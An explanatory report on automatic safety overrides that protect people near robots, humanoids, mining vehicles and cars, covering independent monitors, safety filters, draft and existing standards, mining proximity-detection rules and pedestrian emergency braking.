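A filter often runs on the same computer as the planning software, so one fault can disable both. An independent safety monitor avoids this by having its own processor, ideally its own sensors, and a direct connection to the brakes or motor controllers. The planner cannot switch the monitor off or change its limits.

Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) developed a safety monitor for unmanned ground vehicles. According to NREC's *Safety for UGVs*, the monitor is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems and stops or slows the vehicle when a safety rule is broken. The rules can vary with the mission and how close people are. Engineers can also test and verify the vehicle's safe behaviour independently.

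Separate testing matters more when the planner is a large learned model. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model for most of the ratings. The best met only a fraction of the criteria. Engineers can check a monitor that compares a distance with a limit, even when they cannot readily check every movement the model might produce.

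A filter makes a learned controller safer, but not safe enough to run unmonitored. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports benchmark tests in which a filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. The share with recorded contact between the robot and the hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The robot completed its task about as often with the filter as without it. Even a 13% collision rate would be unacceptable around people.

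NREC's monitor can stop or slow a vehicle but does not steer it. To steer, it would have to detect free space and predict who might walk into it, which would require much of the perception that it is supposed to check. That is a good reason to let a filter change the course and to give the independent monitor only the power to stop. Ding and colleagues made a similar distinction in their humanoid cell. The robot has its own obstacle stop based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they left it out of their safety case because they had not established its independence or reliability. The safety case relies instead on a light curtain outside the robot.

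### Shielding

Shielding replaces an unsafe command with a backup action instead of looking for the nearest safe command. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, applied it to a simulated robot car sharing the road with people. Their shield works with any planner, even one that ignores people. Before each step, the shield allows the planner's proposed action only if the car could still brake safely to a standstill afterward. Otherwise, the car takes its backup action, which is to brake gradually without changing direction. A safe stop is always available because the previous step had to pass the same test.

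The calculation depends on what the person might do. Inala and colleagues assume that people avoid a collision if they can, and that they allow for the possibility that the robot will brake. Without this assumption, a car would have to keep a very large distance to be safe from someone trying to cause a crash. The model assumes that a human driver who can't otherwise guarantee safety will brake at least half as hard as the robot while steering up to 18 degrees either way. The shield has to be safe for every combination of these responses.

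Researchers tested the shield in merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. In results averaged over 100 simulations with simulated people, an aggressive planner often crashed without the shield but never with it, and the shield delayed it only slightly. Eighteen volunteers then controlled the human car from a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to beat the robot. The shield still prevented many crashes, but not all. A conventional planner that predicted people's movements was somewhat safer with the volunteers but much slower.

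Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as the simulated people allowed, and they argue that more cautious settings would have protected the volunteers too. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The difference between the two results shows how much the shield's safety depends on the simulated people behaving like real ones.

Other tests used different backup actions. On a highway, the car pulled over, as driverless taxis also do. In another test, the shield was not allowed to stop the car in an intersection, so the car drove through and braked on the far side. It took slightly longer to reach its goal and remained safe with simulated people. A designer can therefore choose a different safe state for each place, as long as the machine can reliably determine its location.

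### Tests on physical robots

Parma and colleagues tested barrier filters on a robot arm hanging from a ceiling. A camera tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a radar sensor provided a second check on the person's position. To calculate the safety margin h, the controller predicted how small the gap would become if the arm began braking immediately, given the person's speed and acceleration, then subtracted a minimum of 25 cm. It used this predicted gap instead of the current distance and repeated the calculation 500 times a second.

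They compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, using recorded human movements:

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down but stays on its path | 41 | 100% |
| May leave its path freely | 994 | 62.91% |
| Slows down and may leave its path within limits | 789 | 92.91% |

The arm that had to stay on its path took about six minutes per lap, while the one that could deviate within limits took 19 seconds. A crew would have a strong incentive to bypass a safeguard that slowed work so much. But the arm that could move freely swung into the operator's workspace, where it might confuse the person it was avoiding. That person was also a recording and could not react to the arm, whereas a real person might have stepped back or into its new path.

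The physical arm deviated from its path by an average of 1.1 cm with the limits, down from 2.3 cm without them. When a person moved quickly towards it, the arm reversed, as in the worked example. At times, h was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because its motors could not reverse it immediately. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but their own recording shows that the guarantee fails when the required movement exceeds what the motors can do. They suggest increasing the minimum distance, which would make the arm retreat from people earlier.

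In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) put a filter on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and had it walk outdoors among pedestrians using only its own sensors. The filter changes the speed and direction commands sent to the walking software, which controls the joints. A walking robot doesn't follow such commands exactly, so Yang and colleagues first recorded its errors while it walked without obstacles. The filter uses these errors to keep the probability that the robot will come too close within a set number of steps below a limit the user chooses. If the limit were 1% per encounter, a robot that met 200 people a day could still come too close to two of them.

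*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a test in which an operator remotely steered a humanoid robot's right hand towards an obstacle four times. The safety filter redirected the hand each time without a collision. The robot used printed markers to locate the obstacle. The test shows that a filter can override an operator on real hardware, but four attempts with a marked object are weak evidence of how reliably it would protect a person.

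### What the guarantees assume

A barrier condition can protect only people the sensors detect. If the sensors overestimate a person's distance, the margin shrinks by the same amount. In the worked example, an overestimate of 20 cm would leave the robot 0.8 m from a standing person instead of 1.0 m.

Errors about movement can be worse. Suppose the filter treated everyone as stationary while someone walked towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. The robot would start backing away only once the person was inside the 1.0 m limit, and the gap would shrink towards 0.5 m before the robot retreated as fast as the person advanced. Delay has a similar effect. The humanoid in *FAITH* scans its surroundings ten times a second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm between scans. The paper's hardware tests used boxes and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

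Each guarantee also assumes something about how people move. Parma and colleagues assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and rely on the 25 cm minimum to cover any error. *X-Safe* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee for robot arms even when the controller steers the arm toward a collision. That guarantee holds only in surroundings that hardly move, so it doesn't cover most situations in which a person walks up to the robot.

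A physical buffer can make up for some of these errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot avoiding a pedestrian. The robot's h fell briefly below zero because its sensors were noisy and it did not move exactly as its model predicted. It avoided a collision because the designers had set the limit some distance before contact.

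Evasive movements can also surprise people. In one setting tested in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot arm sped up as its distance to a person shrank so that it could get out of the way sooner. This may be the safest movement if the robot has predicted the person's motion correctly, but the person may see it as an attack and jump back, which would make the prediction wrong.

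### When stopping can make a robot fall

Even the simplest override on a two-legged robot involves choosing a posture. Engineers can build a very reliable stop for an ordinary machine from two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches that cut the power. Ding and colleagues cite a reference design in which this part has about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In their humanoid cell, balancing software replaces the contactors, and nobody has established its failure rate.

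Researchers interrupted the robot's radio link in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. A robot that fell in 22% of its stops would still have about a one in twenty chance of staying upright in all 12.

Stopping also takes longer. Ding and colleagues report a worst-case time of about 1.1 seconds between someone crossing the light curtain and the robot standing still. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m in that time, more than the cell's 1.5 m depth. Most of the delay comes from the robot's legs. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it generally has to put its foot down first. Braking harder could knock the robot over, so it does not always make the person safer.

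Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a monitor that predicts whether a robot could stop safely from its current position. They started simulated stops from positions recorded on a real robot and trained a neural network on the results. The network estimates the probability that the robot will reach a stable standing posture without falling, hitting something it should not or overstraining a joint. In that posture, both feet are on the ground and both arms are raised alongside the body. If the probability falls below a set threshold, the monitor starts the stop itself while the robot is still likely to stop safely.

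With a high threshold, the robot makes more unnecessary stops, and with a low one, it may wait until it can no longer stop without falling. Sun and colleagues ran the monitor on a real G1 but limited it to a known task and environment. Ding and colleagues point out that an estimated probability is not the kind of evidence current safety certification requires.

A standing robot remains a hazard because a flat battery or a software fault can make it fall. If it knelt or lay down, it would no longer need power to stay stable. But getting down takes time and clear floor space, and the person who triggered the override may be standing in that space.

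### ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for self-balancing robots

Existing safety standards do not cover these robots well. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO is therefore developing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1.

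The ISO standard covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels, and whether or not it looks human. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, explains that the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace.

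By June 2026 the project had reached the committee draft stage, and ISO had opened a consultation on the text. The wider ISO vote and final approval come later. According to ZDNet Korea, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and publication is planned for around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

ISO's published summary does not specify a safe state. Franklin identifies falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. The standard might then require that a stopping robot not fall on anyone, without specifying whether it should stand, kneel or lie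 down.

This would leave room for better designs, which is reasonable while nobody knows which posture is safest. It would also make compliance harder to check. An inspector can test whether two contactors cut the power, but would need a way to judge each manufacturer's balancing software. The work by Ding and colleagues suggests that no accepted method exists yet.

Manufacturers may not wait for the ISO 25785-1 standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work outside safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, shortly before the standard is due. He names Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X among the companies with large pre-orders. Robots in homes will need other rules, because ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces where public access is restricted or excluded.

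The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, for example by remote control. A remotely driven humanoid with a safety filter is a borderline case. The operator gives every command, but the filter can change the robot's direction, so the operator no longer has sole control.

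## Mining and earthmoving vehicles: braking without the driver's consent

Mines cannot fence off most of their vehicles. Trucks, loaders and coal-cutting machines share tunnels and roads with people on foot, often in poor light, and the operator may not be able to see someone standing right beside the machine. Mines long relied on training, mirrors and alarms, and left the braking to the operator. South Africa and the United States now require some mining machines to stop automatically when a person comes too close.

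### Why warnings were not enough

The clearest record is for the continuous mining machine, which cuts coal with a rotating drum and passes it back along a conveyor. Its operator rides on board or walks nearby with a remote control. In *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reviewed accidents from 1984 to 2013 and counted 34 deaths involving these machines that a proximity detection system could have prevented. It estimated that such systems could also have prevented about 238 other injuries. Six miners died near continuous mining machines between 2010 and 2013, and a machine crushed another miner in February 2014. MSHA concluded that training and outreach had helped but had not stopped the accidents.

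Such deaths are too rare for a crew to learn much from its own record. At 1.5 deaths a year across roughly 860 machines, a mine with five machines would average about one death every 115 years. Meanwhile, its operators pass close to colleagues on every shift without harm. The German study of defeated guards pointed to the same kind of habit.

The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), a mining industry group, ranks controls against vehicle accidents on a nine-level scale. OpenAutonomy's *EMESRT Level 9 in an Autonomous World* (2025), an article on an industry website, describes levels 1 to 6 as fundamentals such as site design, separate routes for vehicles, procedures and operator qualifications. The top three levels apply while the machine is working:

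| Level | What the system does | Response time | Who brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, awareness | Shows the surroundings through cameras, mirrors or displays | Minutes | Operator |
| 8, advice | Sounds or shows an alert when something is too close | Seconds | Operator |
| 9, intervention | Slows or brakes the vehicle | Milliseconds | Machine |

Only level 9 is a proximity override. A level 8 alert has to come earlier than automatic braking would, because the operator needs time to react. It therefore sounds for many people who would have walked clear anyway, and operators may learn to ignore it.

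### A level 9 event from detection to standstill

Suppose a haul truck is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a mechanic who is kneeling on the road 75 m ahead. With illustrative numbers, a level 9 event could run like this:

| Stage | Truck's speed | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the mechanic and evaluates the signal for 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 70 m |
| An alarm sounds and the driver does nothing for 2 s | 10 m/s | 50 m |
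| The system slows the truck at 1 m/s² | 10 to 4 m/s | 8 m |
| The system brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 4 m/s to standstill | 4.8 m |

The driver can prevent automatic braking by applying the brakes during the alarm. Once automatic braking starts, pressing the accelerator has no effect if the design has no cancel function.

The gentle slow-down takes 42 m, but it spares the driver and the load a violent stop. If a wet road halved the deceleration, slowing to 4 m/s would take 84 m, and the truck would hit the mechanic at about 7 m/s. The system would have to brake fully as soon as the driver failed to respond, which would stop the truck in 40 m, 10 m short of the mechanic. To select the right braking, the system needs good information about the truck's speed, load and brakes.

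Detection systems and trucks often come from different companies. In 2021, ISO published Part 2 of ISO 21815, an international standard for collision avoidance on earthmoving machines. According to OpenAutonomy, Part 2 standardizes how another company's detection system connects to a machine's controls. The detection system can request a slow-down or a stop, and the machine's own controller can carry it out. This lets a mine choose the detection system separately from the truck, but a standard connection doesn't show that the sensors detect people reliably.

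On driverless trucks, level 9 has a different purpose because there is no driver to warn. OpenAutonomy describes it as an independent layer, often with its own sensors, that can brake when the driving software makes a mistake. NREC's safety monitor for unmanned ground vehicles works on the same principle. Many mines also run driverless trucks alongside manned vehicles and crews on foot, whose movements the trucks' software does not control.

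### South Africa's rules for trackless machines

In South Africa, the Department of Mineral Resources' *Regulations Relating to Machinery and Equipment* (2015) require automatic braking on some trackless mobile machines, meaning self-propelled mining machines that do not run on rails. Where there is a significant risk of hitting pedestrians, employers must equip underground diesel machines with a system that detects anyone nearby and warns both that person and the operator. If nobody acts to prevent the collision, the system must slow the machine to a safe speed and then apply the brakes. Similar duties apply to electric and battery-powered machines, except shovels, bucket wheel excavators and overburden drills.

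For diesel machines in open pits, the detailed requirements cover only collisions between two machines. The employer has a general duty to take "reasonably practicable measures" to protect a mechanic in front of a truck, but the regulations do not specifically require the truck to brake for a pedestrian.

The operator gets the first chance to act, and the regulations provide no way to continue once the brakes have come on. They also don't specify a distance, a safe speed or a procedure for restarting, and they don't define what counts as action. A driver who steers slightly to one side has acted, though perhaps not enough, so the designer has to decide whether the truck should still brake.

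The system on a diesel machine must also "fail to safe". Engineers normally call a machine fail-safe if it goes to a harmless state when a part breaks. The South African definition instead requires a system to activate and do its job without human intervention and without harming anyone. No braking system can guarantee that last condition, taken literally, because a hard stop may injure the driver.

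The regulations took effect three months after their publication on 27 February 2015, but the minister held back the clauses on automatic slowing and braking for diesel machines. A lawyer quoted in Engineering News' *Mine health, safety amendment still not effective* attributed the delay to uncertainty about suitable fail-to-safe technology. In the meantime, the law required electric loaders to brake for pedestrians, while diesel loaders only had to give a warning.

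The minister brought the remaining clauses into force on 21 December 2022, almost eight years after publishing them. Mining Weekly's *Trackless mobile machinery is mining’s new burning issue, ENSafrica safety webinar hears* (2023) reports that there was no transitional period and that South African mines were reporting 17 deaths involving trackless machines at the time. Mining Focus Africa's *South Africa’s DMRE puts Level 9 vehicle intervention for collision avoidance* reports that most mines did not comply and had to apply for exemptions with detailed timetables. The legal duty falls on employers, but, as Engineering News' *TMM anti-collision system regulations may have implications for mining equipment OEMs* points out, they depend on machine manufacturers to design and supply the systems. In October 2025 OpenAutonomy still described mining companies as racing to reach level 9, especially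 in South Africa.

This history makes it hard to measure the law's effect, because a comparison of deaths before and after December 2022 would count many machines as protected while their owners were still applying for exemptions.

### The US rule for continuous mining machines

The US rule, 30 CFR 75.1732, covers fewer machines but is more specific about when they must stop. It took effect in March 2015 and gave mining companies until March 2018 to equip the last of their older machines. It exempts full-face machines, which cut the whole width of a tunnel at once, because MSHA found no history of accidents with them.

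The system must stop the machine before it touches a miner and keep it stopped while any miner remains inside the programmed stop zone. It must give a warning first, but it stops the machine whether or not the operator responds. The system only has to stop the machine from driving (which miners call tramming) and from swinging its conveyor. The rest of the machine can stay powered, which avoids the wear from repeated shutdowns.

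MSHA originally proposed that the machine stop at least 3 feet (0.9 m) from a miner. Mining companies and manufacturers objected that slippery floors, variable magnetic fields and delays in the machine's relays made a fixed distance impractical. NIOSH, the research institute that recommended barriers around early robots, also opposed the proposal. It argued that future systems might locate each miner and block only the movements that endanger that miner, which would reduce unnecessary stops. The final rule lets each mining company set the distance, as long as the machine stops before contact.

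The largest exception is for cutting. MSHA requires neither a warning nor a stop while the machine is cutting coal, because a remote operator has to stand close to cut properly, and a stop zone would push the operator back into the path of the shuttle cars that haul the coal away. All 34 preventable deaths happened while the machine was tramming or repositioning, which supports the exception. But NIOSH warned that the approved systems could not distinguish a machine cutting coal from one running its drum without cutting. If a system treats a running drum as cutting, an operator could suspend the protection by leaving the drum on while moving the machine.

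If a machine-mounted part of the system fails, the rule requires the system to prevent the machine from moving. The only exception is an emergency move from an unsafe place to one where a crew can repair the machine, with a warning signal on throughout. MSHA gives the example of a machine stranded under unsupported roof. Some commenters wanted permission to keep working with a faulty system for up to 24 hours, using other precautions, but MSHA refused.

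If the system is working properly, the exception does not let the operator move the machine to free a pinned miner. Rescuers might be able to remove the miner's tag and take it out of the stop zone, but the rule does not mention this.

### What a worn tag can detect

All four systems that MSHA had approved by 2015 relied on a tag worn by the miner. Generators on the machine produce a magnetic field that weakens with distance, and the system uses the field strength at the tag to estimate how far away the miner is. This works in dust and darkness, but it can't detect a miner without a tag, so the rule requires mining companies to provide one for everyone on the working section, an average of seven people.

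A miner can bypass a tag-based override by leaving the tag behind or hanging it on a hook. The operator cannot bypass it this way for a colleague who is wearing a tag, so the bystander keeps some control. A remote operator who finds the stops annoying could still remove their own tag, but would then be the person most at risk.

Accuracy depends on where the miner wears the tag. A machine might stop short of a tag on a miner's belt but still hit an outstretched arm. MSHA suggests hanging a tag from the roof, driving the machine towards it and checking whether the machine would have touched a miner wearing it. Someone must also check the system on every shift, because the automatic fault detection may miss some damage, such as a field generator that has come off the machine.

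Electromagnetic interference can affect both the tags and other equipment. MSHA knew of cases of handheld radios disrupting a remote control, a methane monitor and an air-monitoring system. Commenters also worried about miners kneeling near loops of cable in low tunnels. MSHA answered that the approved systems used different frequencies and much weaker signals than other mine equipment, and that it had seen no harmful interference with the 425 systems already in use.

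Most of the 425 machines in that record were working with a single tag, the operator's, so it is reassuring about one tag per machine but provides little evidence about seven. MSHA had observed two systems working properly with several tags. It also knew that in one earlier system, the warning and stop zones had grown unintentionally when two or more tags were near the machine. This did not break the rule, since the machine still stopped before contact. The rule sets no limit on unnecessary stops, so a system can comply and still interrupt work often enough to make miners want to leave their tags behind.

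### Deaths, false stops and lost production

MSHA's *Final Rule on Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines* (2015), written before the compliance deadlines, projects that it will prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. Preventing 0.9 deaths a year would be a reduction of about 80% from the long-run average of 1.1 deaths a year.

Results would take years to show. If deaths continued at the old average, about one year in three would still have none, and three such years in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. A fall in deaths could also reflect a decline in coal mining, so a fair comparison would need the number of hours worked near the machines. In a reply published by the People's Assembly (2015), South Africa's minister also expected new regulations to reduce deaths and injuries, but gave no figure, and promised to monitor them.

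There is also little evidence on how reliably these systems detect people. One commenter told MSHA that no system had proved reliable enough underground to serve as a safety device. MSHA replied that its own tests and demonstrations showed the four approved systems to be effective, but it gave no rate of missed detections or false stops. Its approval of the systems does not show that they detect people reliably, because that approval concerns whether the equipment could ignite an explosive atmosphere.

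Claims about how these systems affect production come largely from people who sell or promote the technology. In the September 2023 issue of Australian Mining, Auto Control Systems described a 3D camera system that recognizes the reflective material on high-visibility clothing and can sound an alarm or block some of a drill rig's movements. The company said that the system does not affect production, partly because a supervisor can switch off a damaged system and let the machine keep working. The US rule forbids this on continuous mining machines. Like a tag system, the camera system also depends on what people wear, and someone whose vest is dirty or missing may be harder to detect.

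Even short false stops can reduce a fleet's output. If a truck makes three trips an hour and loses one minute per trip to a false stop, it loses 5% of its working time, so a fleet of 20 such trucks would lose the output of one. OpenAutonomy notes that stopping driverless trucks whenever they pass each other would badly hurt productivity, so modern systems adjust their thresholds in recognized situations such as passing places and loading areas. This is a form of muting, and it is safe only if the system can still detect a mechanic on foot in a passing place.

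### A button for dismissing false obstacles

On a driverless vehicle, a false stop can last until somebody in a control room deals with it. *Operator Instigated False Positive Muting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winward, Merkley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a button for dealing with such stops. It is a European patent application by the company Autonomous Solutions, published in May 2026, and publication does not mean it has been granted. In 2015, Raven Industries obtained a US patent on handling false obstacle alerts in driverless vehicles.

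The vehicle follows a path it receives from a base station. When its sensors find a possible obstacle, it brakes and sends the base station the obstacle's location. The operator sees information about the obstacle on a screen, next to an override button. If the operator presses the button, the base station sends an override message and the vehicle continues along the same path.

Some versions in the application add precautions. The vehicle may send part of its sensor data along with the location, and it may continue at less than 5 mph (8 km/h). The base station may also have to keep repeating the override message, so that the vehicle slows down again if the messages stop. The broadest claim includes none of these precautions, so it covers a vehicle that reports only the obstacle's location and then resumes its original speed.

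In this design, the operator decides that nobody is there, possibly with only a location and some data from the same sensors that reported the obstacle. The operator could recognise dust in a camera image but not from a location alone. The claims do not require a second sensor to confirm the operator's judgement, and they make no distinction between people and other obstacles.

Repeating the message makes the design safer if the operator has to hold the button down, as when driving a stuck pallet clear of a light curtain. The claims do not require the operator to hold it, so software could keep sending the message after a single press. The vehicle would then stop if the connection failed, but not if the operator looked away. Even at 5 mph, a one-second timeout would add 2.2 m to the vehicle's stopping distance.

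There is still a good case for some way to dismiss a false obstacle. Without one, a crew may have to drive out and walk up to a vehicle that has stopped for a cloud of dust, which exposes them to the traffic that automation was supposed to keep them away from. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path* offers a narrower method for automated vehicles, in which a remote operator corrects the vehicle's list of detected objects and its map of occupied space by removing a false detection or an object that the vehicle can safely ignore. The vehicle could still brake for a person who appeared elsewhere on the path. Preliminary tests indicated that operators could resolve such situations this way, but an operator could still remove a person by mistake.

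### Tampere's Safety Reasoning Module

The Safety Reasoning Module, a concept from Tampere University in Finland, would let software decide what protection is needed. De Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, contrasts it with an ordinary safety function, which always responds the same way, such as by stopping a machine when a light beam is interrupted. The module would use sensor data, with either fixed rules or AI, to assess the danger and choose a response, which separate safety functions would then carry out.

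The module would therefore use sensor data to decide whether somebody is in danger. A human supervisor, in the cab or at a remote station, would stay ready to intervene if the machine made a mistake. Tampere University describes this as protecting people without taking control away from the human. That is true of the power to stop the machine but less true of the power to make it continue, because de Koning developed the concept for a new European regulation that requires safety functions to work even if a remote supervisor orders otherwise.

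In *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025) examined such a module for a forestry machine that fells trees and cuts them into logs. They considered automating the step in which the machine feeds a log through for inspection while the supervisor sits in the cab. The module would have to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger. They found that current hardware and software limited the module, and that it might not be able to reduce the risk enough in this case.

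This was a demanding test, but it was done on paper, and nobody had built the module. The person most at risk was also the supervisor, who knows about the machine and can influence it. A bystander walking up to a driverless loader would be harder to protect, because their position would not be known in advance and the module would first have to detect them.

The Finnish research is also relevant to the override button in the patent application. Tampere University's *Marea de Koning* (2025), a summary of her dissertation, reports that human oversight remains necessary for now but that people struggle to monitor complex automated systems for long periods. They become less alert and react more slowly. An operator in that state is more likely to dismiss a real person as a false obstacle, the mistake that counts most heavily against such a button in the expected-harm model.

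## Pedestrian emergency braking in cars, and the Tempe crash

Cars pass within a metre or two of people on pavements all day, so they cannot stop for everyone who comes within a fixed distance. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) instead estimates whether the car is about to hit somebody. A person walking into the road 20 metres ahead may trigger it, but a person waiting at the kerb should not. Once triggered, AEB brakes the car even if the driver's foot is still on the accelerator.

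### How the car decides

A camera, often combined with radar, looks for people ahead. The software estimates the time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards someone standing 25 metres away has 1.8 seconds left. If the person is crossing, the software must also predict whether they will be in the car's path when it arrives.

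Any of these estimates can be wrong, so the car acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. A shadow may look like a person in one camera image and not in the next. Designers can require the person to appear in several images in a row, or require the radar to confirm the camera's detection. If the extra check takes 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4 metres.

The car usually warns the driver before it brakes. A false warning does less harm than false braking, so designers can trigger the warning on weaker evidence. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes. When a child runs out from between parked cars, there may be no time to warn the driver first, and the alarm and the brakes start together.

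Cars travelling at the same speed do not all start emergency braking at the same point. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tested three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, and the time to collision at which they began to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds. The carmakers' trade association cites this result in a petition summarized in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 0.15 seconds, which can be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

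### Fewer false stops, harder impacts

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s² immediately. A pedestrian walks towards the road from the side at 5 km/h, on course to meet the middle of the bonnet. The result depends on when the car starts to brake:

| Time to collision when braking starts | Distance left | What the car does | Where the pedestrian is at that moment |
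|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 16.7 m | Stops 4.6 m short | 0.77 m outside the car's path |
| 0.9 s | 12.5 m | Stops 0.4 m short | 0.35 m outside the car's path |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | Hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h | Just inside the car's path |

At 1.2 seconds before a predicted impact, the pedestrian can still stop at the kerb, as most people who walk up to a busy road do. A car that brakes this early will therefore brake for many people who were never going to step out. At 0.6 seconds, the pedestrian is already in front of the car, so the danger is almost always real, but the car can no longer stop in time. Braking is still worthwhile because an impact at 28 km/h has less than a third of the energy of one at 50 km/h.

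Real brakes also need time to build pressure. With a 0.2-second delay, the car that began braking at 0.9 seconds would hit the pedestrian at 22 km/h instead of stopping just short.

Factory designers avoid this dilemma by assuming the person will keep walking towards the robot. If car designers did the same, cars would brake for nearly everyone approaching a kerb. The Czech complaint about cars braking for pedestrians who clearly mean to wait is about a milder form of this problem.

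### What drivers may cancel

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to cars and vans, requires manufacturers to let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver can do this with any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency. The regulation gives two examples, pressing the accelerator to the floor and operating the indicator. The manufacturer decides which actions count, possibly including steering, and lists them when it applies for approval.

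Manufacturers may also fit an off-switch. Turning the system off must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h. The system must switch itself back on the next time the driver starts the car.

The US standard, FMVSS 127, restricts the switch much more tightly. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text as of August 2026, forbids manufacturers from providing a control that puts the system in a mode that does not meet the performance requirements. Police vehicles may have a secure off-switch. Other vehicles may turn the system off when the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another vehicle system that would interfere with it is active. The system must return to its default mode each time the driver switches on the ignition, unless the vehicle is still in low-range four-wheel drive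 from the previous trip.

FMVSS 127 has no clause on whether a driver can cancel the braking with the pedals or steering wheel. In the pedestrian tests, testers release the accelerator within half a second of the warning or the start of braking and keep the car almost straight, so the tests do not cover a driver who presses the accelerator or swerves. A manufacturer could apparently let a hard press on the accelerator cancel the braking and still pass, but the standard's general duty to brake before an imminent collision has no exception for a driver who accelerates.

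| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | May interrupt braking if the manufacturer lists it | No specific rule |
| Steering | May interrupt braking if the manufacturer lists it | No specific rule |
| Off-switch | Allowed under conditions | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
| Pedestrian tests | Daylight; some impact allowed at higher speeds | Daylight and darkness; no contact allowed |

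The off-switch probably matters more than the accelerator override. Full braking from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds, so a driver who needs one second to understand what is happening has 0.7 seconds left to cancel the braking. Turning the system off leaves pedestrians without this protection for a whole trip, including those the driver has not noticed. The accelerator override is also risky because a frightened driver may press the pedal by mistake, and the system can't easily distinguish this from a decision to continue.

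The ban on an off switch also has a drawback, because a driver whose car repeatedly brakes for no reason cannot turn the system off while waiting for a repair. Carmakers asked NHTSA for permission to fit a switch, but it refused, saying the rule already addressed their concerns.

### What the pedestrian tests demand

UN Regulation 152 requires a car's emergency braking system to work at least between 20 and 60 km/h and to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In the daylight test, a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h. The car must avoid hitting the dummy at the lower test speeds, but at higher speeds it may hit the dummy if it has slowed enough.

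FMVSS 127 requires the system to operate at all speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the tests, the car must not touch the dummy at all:

| Test | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
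| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

Testers run the dark tests at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, using low beams in some runs and high beams in others. The track is dry, and they don't test in rain or fog. Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA rejected both requests.

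There are also two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Neither test includes a person. A car could therefore pass the whole standard even if it braked for everyone waiting at a kerb, but it would fail if it braked slightly too late for a pedestrian in its path. This gives manufacturers a reason to make cars brake early, and a test with a pedestrian who stops at the kerb would offset that incentive.

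### The US rule in late 2026

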